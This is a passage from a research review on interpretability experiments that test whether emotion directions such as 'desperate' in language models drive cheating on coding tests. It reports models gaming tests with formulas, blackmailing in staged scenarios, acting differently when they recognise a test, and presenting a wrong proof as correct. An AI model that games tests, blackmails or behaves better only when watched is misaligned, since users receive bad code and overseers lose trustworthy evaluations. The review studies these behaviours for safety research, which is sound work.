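Measuring the "desperate" reading after the ablation shows only whether later layers have written the same direction back, but those layers could also support cheating in some other way. To check for this, the experimenter can give both runs the same text up to the point of decision and compare how much each later layer contributes to the score for the formula. A layer that contributes more after the ablation may be compensating. Holding its output at the value from the unaltered run shows how much of the cheating depends on that compensation.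 Neither of these studies removed an emotion direction, so it is unclear how much self-repair to expect in the coding task.

### Emotion information outside the direction

An ablation can work as intended and still leave much of the relevant information in the model. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict sentiment from either the eight emotion readings or the full activation. On movie reviews, classifiers using the full activation were 89% accurate for the smaller Qwen model and 91% for the larger one, compared with 82% and 79% for those using the emotion readings. On tweets, the gap was about 3 points. Some sentiment information therefore lay outside the emotion directions, especially for reviews.

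Emotions may also differ from each other along many dimensions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* estimates that the variation among 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B is spread across about 17 dimensions. This number is probably too high, because it includes noise and is based on how accurately a classifier can tell each pair of emotions apart. The average accuracy in Gemma was above 90%, which makes most pairs look about equally far apart and raises the estimate.

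To check for leftover information, the experimenter can train a new classifier on the ablated activations and test whether it distinguishes transcripts with repeated failure from matched ones without it. A classifier trained before the ablation may fail only because it relied on the removed direction. If the new classifier succeeds, the null result is weak evidence about desperation in general, although the model may not use the information the classifier finds. Ablating the direction at only some tokens has a similar weakness, because attention can bring the emotion information back from the other tokens.

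### Activations outside the normal range

The simplest cause of false positives is an intervention that puts the model into a state it never reaches by itself, as zero ablation can. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M, the final residual stream became shorter on all the tokens they examined. When they instead replaced the head's output with its output from another text, the stream became shorter on 91% of tokens. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token, because the resulting rescaling of the stream outweighed the loss of the head.

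Combining ordinary values can also produce an abnormal activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all ordinary activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Keeping each value within its usual range therefore doesn't guarantee an ordinary activation.

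The departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which it changes the decision. One of its units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero for every ordinary input. The experimenter takes an activation from class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the unit to 0.5, and this alone switches the network's decision to class A. The intervention appears to confirm how the network chooses class A, but the unit responsible never takes part in an ordinary decision. Emotion directions are also differences between averages, so adding one could have the same kind of effect.

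An effect that appears only under zero ablation or strong steering may be an artifact of abnormal activations. To check, the experimenter can repeat the test with mean ablation or with values from a matched run, and reduce the steering strength until the readings fall within the range of unaltered runs. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing interventions in several contexts, because an abnormal activation may have no visible effect in one context but change the output in another.

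### Dormant pathways

Even a patch no larger than the natural difference between two runs can activate a pathway that ordinary runs don't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

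Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run with input 5, along a direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch does this by taking the difference between the runs in the first value, which has no effect on the output, and putting half of it into the dormant second value. It therefore only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

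The same study found a similar case in GPT-2 when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. The researchers trained a direction in one feedforward layer to have as large an effect as possible. Patching along this direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, while patching the layer's full hidden activation increased the lead by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

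Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test can reject a correct direction. They applied it to the third hidden value in the small network, which plainly carries the signal, and only 20% of the effect remained. The effect fell that far because the remaining part of the direction was left at its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, restores the full effect. But rescaling also restores the full effect for the direction that uses the dormant value, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions in this network either.

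Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching along the trained direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They would regard a confirmed dormant pathway as an interesting discovery about the network rather than an illusion. That may be reasonable if the question is what the network can do, but a pathway the model never uses in ordinary runs can't explain why it cheats in them.

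### How to detect a dormant pathway

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested detection methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. An obvious method measures how far the altered activation is from ordinary ones. Two common distance measures did worse than guessing on a task about choosing "he" or "she", because successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were.

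Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. If this removes most of the preference for the answer, the intervention probably relied on abnormal activity. The method distinguished the two kinds of success well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons beyond their usual range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. Self-repair can also distort the result, because limiting some neurons may cause later ones to compensate.

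In unmodified models, the method flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including those that added a difference between averages. This is somewhat reassuring for emotion directions. But the tasks involved choosing a single word, and the method would usually have missed a pathway made up of ordinary-looking neurons.

Another check is to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. Suppose patching along "desperate" lowers cheating by 40 points, but patching the whole activation at the same place lowers it by only 20. Patching the rest of the activation must then raise cheating by about 20 points. If patching the whole activation has no effect, the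 result for "desperate" is not evidence that the model passes information about failure through that place.

Directions trained to have a large effect often have a larger one than the whole activation, typically scoring two to three times as high in a published benchmark. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training the directions to match the whole activation's effect instead. In most of their tasks, directions computed as differences between averages already had effects close to the whole activation's, so they needed no such correction. An emotion direction built from averages is therefore a safer choice than one trained to change the cheating rate. These results come from patching, so they may not carry over to steering or ablation.

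If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the direction acts through a dormant pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts one direction in GPT-2's residual stream as genuine, even though its effect was larger than that of the whole activation (141% compared with 124%).

### Components common to all text

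An emotion direction can pick up a pattern that is present in all text. In the two Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, one such component accounted for over 99% of the variation on neutral text. Even a slight overlap with such a component can dominate the direction's readings. Suppose readings vary by 100 along the common component and by 2 along the emotion. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the common component picks up a variation of 5 from it, more than twice the variation from the emotion.

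Before the researchers removed the main neutral component at each layer, the directions barely distinguished emotions. Averaged over all layers, a randomly chosen text with the right emotion had a higher reading than one with another emotion about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the component raised this to 88% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

The common component can also make emotion look more important than it is. When the larger model classified movie reviews, ablating the original emotion directions lowered its accuracy by 4.17 points, but ablating the cleaned ones lowered it by only 0.33. On tweets, the loss fell only from 9.67 to 7 points, so the common component explains less of the loss there. Cleaning may also discard some real emotional content, which is a reason to report both sets of results.

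If a direction's readings vary as much on neutral text as on emotional text, the direction is probably contaminated. The experimenter can confirm this by comparing the direction with the main components of neutral text, then running the main test before and after removing them from the direction. Contamination can also cause a false negative. It probably explains why steering with the uncleaned valence direction had less effect than steering with the strongest random direction.

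### When the model breaks down

Strong steering can make a model produce nonsense, which a grader may mistake for a change in behavior. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* steered Llama-3-70B toward joy or anger at the same strength and had three blinded raters score its one-sentence replies from 1 to 10.

| Steered toward | Coherence | Emotional tone (1 = strongly negative) |
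|---|---|---|
| Joy | 8.45 | 7.29 |
| Anger | 2.43 | 1.08 |

Steering the model toward anger produced text whose tone was rated almost as negative as possible, but only about half of the words were recognizable English, and roughly 40% of those were expletives. The steering would look like a complete success if judged only by tone. The researchers suggest that it may have pushed the model outside its normal range, or that safety training may have made anger harder to express coherently.

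In the coding task, a breakdown could look like better behavior. Suppose that without steering, the model cheats in 60 of 100 runs, is honest in 30 and breaks down in 10. With steering, it cheats in 20, is honest in 10 and breaks down in 70. The cheating rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the model cheats in two-thirds of the coherent runs, the same share as before.

That comparison is only a rough check, because steering might be more likely to break runs that would otherwise have ended in cheating. It is better to lower the steering strength until breakdowns are about as rare as without steering. Someone should also read a sample of transcripts from every condition, including those the grader marked as honest.

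### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave well for that reason alone, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiments. The final version didn't blackmail in these tests, so a null result from ablating "desperate" in it would have been meaningless. The early snapshot avoided this problem, but its results don't necessarily apply to the version people use.

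Test awareness can also produce a false positive. Steering toward desperation might focus the model on the story and make it less likely to recognize that the situation is staged. The model would then blackmail more often, even if desperation had no other influence on its decision. In the coding task, a time limit that no honest solution can meet might also lead the model to identify the task as a possible test of its honesty.

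Steering an emotion may also change how much the model suspects it is being tested, so experimenters should record how often it mentions being tested in each condition. A difference between conditions is a warning sign, but a model may suspect a test without saying so. Comparing only the runs with no stated suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because steering may influence which runs those are. A better check is to extract a direction for test awareness, clamp it at the same value in all conditions, and see whether the emotion still has an effect. Making the scenario more realistic also helps, because it leaves less suspicion for steering to change.

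### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check first for problems that would invalidate every later result. Steps 1 to 6 apply to any experiment, steps 7 to 9 to an apparent effect, and steps 10 to 12 to a null result.

| Step | Check | Warning sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure the direction's readings on neutral text | They vary as much as on emotional text | Contamination by a common component |
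| 2 | Run the task without intervening | The model almost never cheats, or often mentions a test | No behavior to prevent, or test awareness |
| 3 | Patch the whole activation at the chosen place | Cheating doesn't change | The effect of failure may take another route |
| 4 | Intervene within the normal range and measure the reading in later layers | The reading returns | Incomplete removal or self-repair |
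| 5 | Read transcripts from every condition | More nonsense or unfinished runs | Breakdown |
| 6 | Compare how often the model mentions a test | The rate differs between conditions | Test awareness |
| 7 | Repeat with random and matched control directions | Controls have a similar effect | The effect isn't specific to emotion |
| 8 | Try mean ablation, weaker steering and other contexts | The effect disappears | Abnormal activations |
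| 9 | Compare with step 3, then keep later neurons within their usual range | The direction exceeds the whole activation, or the effect disappears | A dormant pathway |
| 10 | Train a new classifier on the ablated activations | It still detects repeated failure | Relevant information outside the direction |
| 11 | Compare later layers' contributions with and without the ablation | A layer contributes more afterward | Self-repair |
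| 12 | Remove the other candidate signals as well | Cheating falls only when several are gone | Redundant causes |

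## What necessity and sufficiency results establish about a functional state

Suppose both halves of the missing experiment worked. Giving the model the "desperate" reading that repeated failure produces made it cheat, and holding the reading at its no-failure value stopped the cheating. It would be natural to conclude that repeated failure puts the model into a functional state of desperation, meaning one with the causes and effects of desperation, whether or not the model feels anything. The argument for this conclusion has five steps.

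1. Adding the direction produces cheating, and blocking it stops the cheating that follows repeated failure.
2. The activation along the direction is therefore a cause of the cheating.
3. The direction represents desperation.
4. Desperation is the state that hopeless situations bring about and that leads to reckless solutions.
5. After repeated failure, the model is therefore in a state that works the way desperation works.

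Matched controls test whether the direction represents desperation. Even if every control supported that interpretation, the model might only be representing desperation as content, and that content might influence its code. Step 4 also describes little of what desperation does, since the experiment covers only one trigger and one behavior.

### From an intervention to a cause

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), explains causation through interventions. On his account, the reading causes cheating if some intervention on the reading would change how often the model cheats. The intervention must override whatever normally sets the reading, affect cheating only through the reading, and not coincide with some other cause of cheating. Patching along the direction comes close to meeting these conditions. Steering meets them less closely, because failure can still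 raise the reading while the experimenter shifts it, but steering can also reveal a cause.

Meeting these conditions shows that the reading helps cause the behavior, but not that it measures desperation, because the direction may also carry other information, such as how many tests have failed.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are also too strong for most causes. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie gives the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit was not sufficient on its own, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an arsonist could have started a fire. It was a cause because it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire.

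The "desperate" signal is at most a cause of this kind. Adding it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat in every run of the list-summing task, but the cheat also depended on the numbers in the test lists being evenly spaced, which let the model use a formula. With irregular lists, the same signal might not have led to cheating, because the model might have found no formula to exploit. A calm model might also cheat if it treated passing the tests as the whole assignment.

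Many biology papers call a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behavior if activating it triggers the behavior and silencing it prevents the behavior. In *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara object that in logic the phrase means that one thing occurs exactly when the other does. They propose "indispensable and inducing" instead. If desperation were literally necessary and sufficient for cheating, a team monitoring a model could take a low reading as proof that the model wasn't cheating. Adding and removing the direction in one task can't support that inference.

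### What lesions and stimulation have shown

A removal result can be correct and still establish less than it seems to. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition, damaged the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. The amygdala has a well-documented role in fear, and S.M. showed very little fear when she met snakes and large spiders or watched horror films, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*. Her responses in these situations don't establish that fear requires an amygdala.

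The neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues tried a different trigger. S.M., two other patients with the same disease and 12 healthy people inhaled 35% carbon dioxide, which can signal suffocation. The team expected the patients to feel no fear, because in mice the amygdala detects the gas directly. But the patients gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off their masks (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats*, 2013). They panicked more than the healthy participants and said afterward that the sensations were completely new to them. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) concludes that fear and panic do not require the amygdala, and distinguishes fear of external threats from fear that carbon dioxide triggers inside the body.

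The same mistake is possible with a model. Blocking the "desperate" direction might stop cheating after failed tests but not under a different kind of pressure, such as a shortage of tokens. In one coding session, the "desperate" reading in Claude rose when the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work left. An experimenter could run the blocking test with both triggers. If the block worked only for failed tests, the direction would mediate only one of the ways pressure leads to cheating, much as the amygdala appears to mediate only one of the ways fear arises. The state itself, if there is one, could lie elsewhere in the network.

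Stimulation has a similar weakness, because it can produce a behavior without showing what state the animal is in. Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, activated neurons in a small brain region in male mice. The mice attacked other males, females and inanimate objects. Silencing the region reduced fighting between males. These neurons therefore pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency for aggression, but a mouse that attacks an object under stimulation might be angry, or it might only be carrying out the movements of an attack. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about what else changes in the animal.

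### Writing as a desperate character would

The same doubt applies to steering. Adding the "desperate" direction may make the model write what a desperate character would write, and desperate programmers in stories cut corners. Steering would therefore increase cheating whether it activated only the concept of desperation or an operative state. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, concedes that steering alone can't rule out the concept-only interpretation. A model could learn the rich structure of emotion concepts in human text without having emotions of its own, and those concepts influence what it writes because it uses them to predict text.

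Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the emotion vectors belong to general machinery for modeling characters that the model learned from human writing, but reject the conclusion that they are "just" character simulation. The Assistant is itself a character, and the model performs any task by enacting that character. If the character cheats on a coding task, the user receives the bad code.

Necessity and sufficiency results are good evidence that emotion vectors affect behavior. They don't show that the Assistant is in an operative state of desperation, because they are equally consistent with the model merely representing the Assistant as desperate. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs cases where they predict different results.

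An experiment could show the model the same failure messages either as results of its own attempts or in another agent's log, and then give it a new task. If desperation is a state of the Assistant, its own failures should affect its behavior more. Berg and Kaiser's results give some reason to doubt that the experiment would find this difference, since steering moved the model's own choice almost as much when the text was about a person called Maya. Still, people can also become upset by someone else's misfortune, so an effect of the other agent's failures would not rule out such a state.

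The wording of the failures is also worth varying. Zare argues that evidence for emotion in the model itself would have to track the system's own history of operation in ways that human emotion concepts in the training data can't explain. In the coding task, the error messages could be cheerful or written as bare numbers. If the reading still rose with each failed attempt, gloomy language would not be the cause. This would narrow the character explanation but not rule it out, because the model could still infer that a person in this position would be desperate.

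Effects that stories rarely describe would be harder to explain as imitation of characters. Novelists often write about desperate people who cheat or lie, but they seldom mention how evenly such a person would divide attention between the beginning and end of a long document. A model that only imitates desperate characters would have little to copy, so a consistent change in how it divides attention would suggest that the direction alters processing more generally. This test, too, would need non-emotional directions as controls.

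### Failing to understand the threat

A different objection to the removal half of the argument is that blocking the "desperate" direction may stop the model from detecting that it is in trouble. If it doesn't detect that honest methods have run out, there is little reason for it to look for a shortcut, so cheating would fall. Any other behavior that depends on detecting the problem might fall too.

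Comprehension questions asked during the ablation can separate the two. The experimenter pauses a run at several points, copies the transcript, and asks the questions in the copy with the ablation still active. The original run continues without the questions, so they can't influence whether the model cheats. The experimenter asks the same questions in copies of unaltered runs and of runs with a control direction ablated.

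| What the question tests | Example | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Did the last test pass? | The model has lost track of the failure |
| Inference | Can any honest solution meet the time limit? | It doesn't realize that honest methods have run out |
| Consequences | What happens if no solution passes? | It doesn't know what depends on the result |
| Emotion in others | Which character in this story has run out of hope? | The ablation has removed the concept of desperation |
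| Unrelated ability | What does this other function return? | The ablation has caused general damage |

If cheating falls and the model answers every question as well as before, loss of comprehension is an unlikely explanation, and the direction probably affects what the model does with its understanding. If the model can no longer answer correctly whether the tests failed, the drop in cheating is weak evidence about desperation. If the model gets worse only at the question about other characters, the ablation has removed a concept while leaving the task clear, and the experimenter can't tell whether cheating depended on that concept as content or on a state that shares its representation.

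Correct answers can be misleading because the model may copy the last test result from the transcript even if the computations that plan its next move no longer use it. Questions that require inference can help detect this. It also helps to check behavior that relies on the same knowledge, such as whether the model still tries a new method after a failure and tells the user that the limit can't be met.

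The boundary between comprehension and emotion also depends partly on theory. If emotions arise from a person's evaluation of events, as appraisal theory holds, then knowing that a test failed is comprehension, but treating the failure as a threat may be part of desperation. On that view, an ablation that removed this evaluation and preserved the model's knowledge of the facts would have succeeded, and the lost evaluation would not count as a side effect. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which questions measure comprehension.

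Dang and Ngo designed a related check on whether a model can still portray an emotion in writing. They ablate the direction for happy, sad, angry or afraid, then request a story whose main character feels that emotion. They also request stories about the other three emotions to test whether the model can still portray those, and give it 50 ordinary instructions to test for wider damage. Without ablation, their automatic judge recognized the intended emotion at rates between 57% and 93%, often confusing happy with proud and afraid with nervous, so results under ablation should be compared with those rates. Their ablation acts on the last layer, just before the model outputs a word. Testing the comprehension objection would require the same requests with an ablation in the middle layers, where the model is still interpreting the situation.

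### What a state does beyond causing one behavior

Something needs more than a cause and an effect to count as an emotion, since a sneeze has both. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, argue that emotional behaviors express internal states with general properties that different emotions and species share. These include persistence after the trigger, scaling with the trigger's intensity, generalization across situations and behaviors, and valence (whether the state is good or bad for the animal). The properties don't depend on language or a human brain, so they are useful for studying models.

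Researchers have measured persistence, scaling and generalization in the fear-like state that a dark shadow passing overhead induces in flies. The Simons Foundation's *rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) suggests calling this state an "emotion primitive" because these properties distinguish it from a simple reflex. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state of defensive arousal in Drosophila* (2015), Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues found that shadows drove flies away from food. The flies took a while to return, and they took longer after more shadows.

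*Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues, 2015) later combined these measurements with interventions. Activating one type of neuron in mice drove several defensive actions, and mice needed those neurons for defensive behavior in different contexts. The effects of activation also persisted, scaled and generalized, and they had negative valence. The language-model experiments include interventions but only some of these other measurements.

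Emotion directions mostly track the current text rather than a persistent state. Sofroniew and colleagues question whether persistence is the right requirement for a transformer, which can recall an earlier emotion through attention. A test of lasting influence shouldn't depend on whether the model stores the state continuously or recalls it.

After the model fails repeatedly, the experimenter could tell it the test was faulty, give it an unrelated task, and see whether it still cuts corners more often. The effect should fade as the model does more neutral work. Berg and Kaiser have shown that stored activations can influence a choice after steering ends, even when the text is identical. This establishes one mechanism for such an aftereffect.

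Persistence alone is weak evidence because it is easy to build. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gives agents a separate emotion variable that carries over from turn to turn under a simple update rule. This was enough for the agents to recover after a hostile disturbance and show hysteresis, meaning that their current state depended on how they had reached it. Agents that recomputed the variable at every turn did neither.

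Claude's fear readings rise with the dose of Tylenol a user reports, so the signal can scale with the seriousness of a situation. As an emotion intensifies, behavior can change in kind as well as amount. The Simons Foundation treats an animal's switch from freezing to fleeing to fighting as a change in the scale of an emotion. Claude's move from blackmail to exposing the affair, as more of the "angry" representation was added, looks like a similar escalation.

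However, it is hard to tell a stronger effect from a model breaking down. Sun and colleagues repeated their steering experiments in the open model gpt-oss-20B. A valence setting of +3 raised its accuracy on logic problems from 54.5% to 57.1%, but its output tended to become unstable at valence and dominance settings of +9 and −9. The effect should therefore scale with steering strength within the range of readings that real events produce.

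Describing a stronger emotion in a prompt doesn't guarantee a stronger effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) adds emotional statements before questions and varies their intensity from slight to extreme. Accuracy on medical exam questions stayed close to the baseline in all three models tested. The study measured the models' answers but not their activations along emotion directions, so the statements may not have changed those activations.

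**Generalization.** A functional state should respond to different triggers and affect different behaviors. The evidence on triggers looks promising in Claude, where the "desperate" direction responds to failed tests, a shrinking token budget and the threat of replacement, and the "panicked" direction responds to broken user interfaces and contradictory data. Steering has also changed the same model's preferences, blackmail, cheating and treatment of users. But emotional prompts have less consistent effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found mostly small changes in accuracy across six benchmarks. The effects varied more on tasks that involve reasoning about other people, and whether they raised or lowered accuracy differed between models.

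Zare also considers how widely one representation applies, using conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. The representation should influence output, and steering results support this. It should be coherent, and the sensible arrangement of emotion vectors is partial evidence that it is, though nobody has systematically tested whether readings stay the same when the wording changes. One decoding method should also work across subject domains, which existing studies of different speakers don't establish. The last condition, accuracy, has no direct counterpart for emotions, because a state like desperation can be out of proportion to the situation but not false.

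The causes of the state need the same scrutiny as its effects. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Hiranya Peiris argues that the impossible-proof episode in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview fits poorly with functional emotions. The "desperate" reading dropped, then briefly rose again when the model doubted its trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then increased as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris sees no reason for satisfaction, because the model had achieved nothing.

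This is weaker evidence than Peiris suggests. A student can feel relief at finishing a proof without noticing the mistake, because emotions respond to how a situation seems. The episode would count against functional emotions if the positive readings persisted after the model plainly recognized that its proof was wrong. Both explanations predict that the readings will change when the model believes, or writes as if it believes, that it has found a way out.

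### Blocking several effects at once

The most informative experiment would block one mediator of an event that has several unrelated effects and see which effects disappear. For example, repeated failure might lead a model to use a formula, choose an easier task later, and skip a fact-check for another user. Many signals could cause the first effect, but far fewer could cause all three. If holding the "desperate" reading at its no-failure value removed all three, a single state would explain them better than three separate habits would.

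Steering can provide a prediction in advance. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the reading after repeated failure, and let $\beta_k$ be the change in behavior $k$ for each unit of that reading. The experimenter estimates $\beta_k$ by making small changes to the reading on transcripts with repeated failure. If the response is roughly linear and the whole effect passes through the reading, then

$$\text{TE}_k \approx \beta_k\,\Delta.$$

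The same $\Delta$ has to work for every behavior. In this invented example, repeated failure raises the reading by 2.8, and all effects are in percentage points.

| Behavior after repeated failure | Total effect | Effect per unit of reading | Predicted effect through the reading | Effect left after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on the coding task | 30 | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Chooses the easier of two new tasks | 15 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
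| Skips a fact-check for another user | 12 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Apologizes | 25 | 2 | 6 | 19 |

The reading accounts for nearly all of the increase in cheating, choosing easy tasks and skipping fact-checks. Apologies mostly have another source, perhaps because an apology usually follows a failed attempt. This exception is useful because if the block had removed every effect of failure, including harmless ones, the model might only have stopped noticing that the tests had failed.

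The behaviors tested have to differ enough to rule out other shared causes. Cheating, choosing easy work and skipping checks all save effort, so a direction for "do less work" could produce the same pattern. Adding a behavior that desperation should affect but that saves no effort, such as taking a risky bet, would help rule this out. The experimenter should also repeat the test, blocking urgency instead of desperation, and then the non-emotional part of task badness. If blocking either one removed the same effects, the evidence would support a broad internal state but wouldn't show that the state is desperation.

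No experiment so far has come close to showing this pattern. In Jhaveri and colleagues' rejection experiment, almost all of the extra misbehavior was of one kind, so there was hardly a range of effects to remove. Experimenters therefore need to find an event with broad effects before they intervene on any direction.

Predictions made in advance would also answer the complaint that explanations based on emotions are hard to disprove. According to Peiris, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview and negative ones reduced them, although desperation, a negative emotion, rose before reward hacking. Different emotions may have different effects, but researchers who choose an emotion after seeing each result can explain almost any behavior. If they fix $\Delta$ and every $\beta_k$ before running the block, several of the results could contradict their explanation.

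### Whether emotion directions reorganize processing

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross challenge the idea of functional emotions more broadly in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026). They argue that emotions have two functions, to interpret situations and to reorganize processing in response. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they want to escape. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of fear itself. In their view, Claude's emotion directions only alter what the model produces, much as any other feature of the context would.

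Their objection to the interpretive side is that the vectors are too consistent. Human emotions don't have fixed signatures in the brain, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of imaging studies found no distinct region for each emotion, so a stable "fear" vector looks to them more like a learned concept than a flexible emotional process. But the method guarantees some of this stability, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the stories differ. To learn whether fear in a model varies as much as fear in people, researchers would have to measure how widely individual cases scatter around the average.

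The claim about attention is more serious, though existing evidence doesn't settle it. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure. But a transformer computes its attention weights from the current activations, so changing the residual stream can change which earlier tokens later layers attend to. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that some attention heads may select the preferred of two options by its emotional valence. Researchers could test whether steering toward fear concentrates attention on threatening parts of the text, using an equally strong non-emotional direction as a control.

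A rough equivalent of decision speed in a model is how much it reasons or explores before it acts. Peiris reports that emotion vectors changed how much Claude Mythos Preview deliberated, and that negative emotion vectors made it stop and think. This is a change in processing, but it isn't specific to emotion, because persona vectors such as "perfectionist" had the same effect. The added deliberation also differs from the faster decisions that Goldenberg and Gross associate with fear.

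*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from repeated wins and losses which decks of cards pay off in the long run. Induced anger made agents less sensitive to penalties, and in some combinations of model and agent, they explored less at the start and settled on a strategy sooner. Unlike in studies of people, long-run performance didn't change significantly on average.

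The best available evidence for motivation comes from Berg and Kaiser. Their steered model used a tool to clear its unexplained "adjustment" more often when the steering was negative. Acting to end a condition is closer to motivation than describing it in negative terms. However, this result concerns only valence in one model and does not show a coordinated change in attention and decision speed.

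The disagreement is partly about the definition. Sofroniew and colleagues require only that emotion representations mediate emotion-like behavior, and they have much of the evidence this requires. Goldenberg and Gross also require a sustained reorganization across several systems, and the evidence for that is still fragmentary. They don't require a body, and they accept collective fear in a group of people as an emotion. Showing that one emotion direction changes attention, deliberation and motivation together, with effects that last through an episode, would therefore answer much of their critique.

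### Which conclusions the results permit

An intervention can show what an internal signal does without showing that the model feels anything. Adolphs, in *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, distinguishes emotions as biological functional states from conscious feelings and from the concepts people use to think and talk about emotion. The patients who inhaled carbon dioxide could report panic, but a model's reports of emotion are harder to interpret because it learned to write them from human text. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out one reading in which functional emotion vectors are evidence of what models have imitated rather than of consciousness. But it also uses these findings to support its claim that indicators of consciousness and general intelligence converge.

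The table assumes enough runs and suitable controls. It uses "blocking" for holding the reading at its value without the event.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The reading rises after failure and predicts cheating | The signal carries information related to the situation | That the signal affects cheating |
| Adding the direction increases cheating | The direction can influence the behavior | That it does so in ordinary runs, or that the model is in an emotional state |
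| Adding works, but blocking changes nothing | The direction can influence cheating, and other routes may be enough | That the signal plays no part in ordinary runs |
| Blocking reduces cheating, but the model no longer understands the problem | The ablated signal matters for comprehension | That desperation motivates the cheating |
| Blocking reduces cheating and comprehension stays intact | The signal carries some of the effect of failure in this task | That it is an operative state, or that other triggers work the same way |
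| Adding and blocking both work, and matched non-emotional directions do not | An emotion-related signal is a mediating cause in this task | That the signal has the broader role of desperation |
| Blocking removes several unrelated effects of one event | One internal variable coordinates different behaviors | That the variable is desperation, unless non-emotional directions fail the same test |
| The emotion-specific effects also persist, scale and appear across triggers | A functional state with several properties of animal emotion | That it reorganizes processing as human emotion does |
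| The same state also changes attention, deliberation and motivation together | A functional state that meets most of Goldenberg and Gross's standard | That the model feels anything |
| Adding and blocking both fail in sensitive tests | This direction probably doesn't drive the behavior | That the model has no functional emotions |
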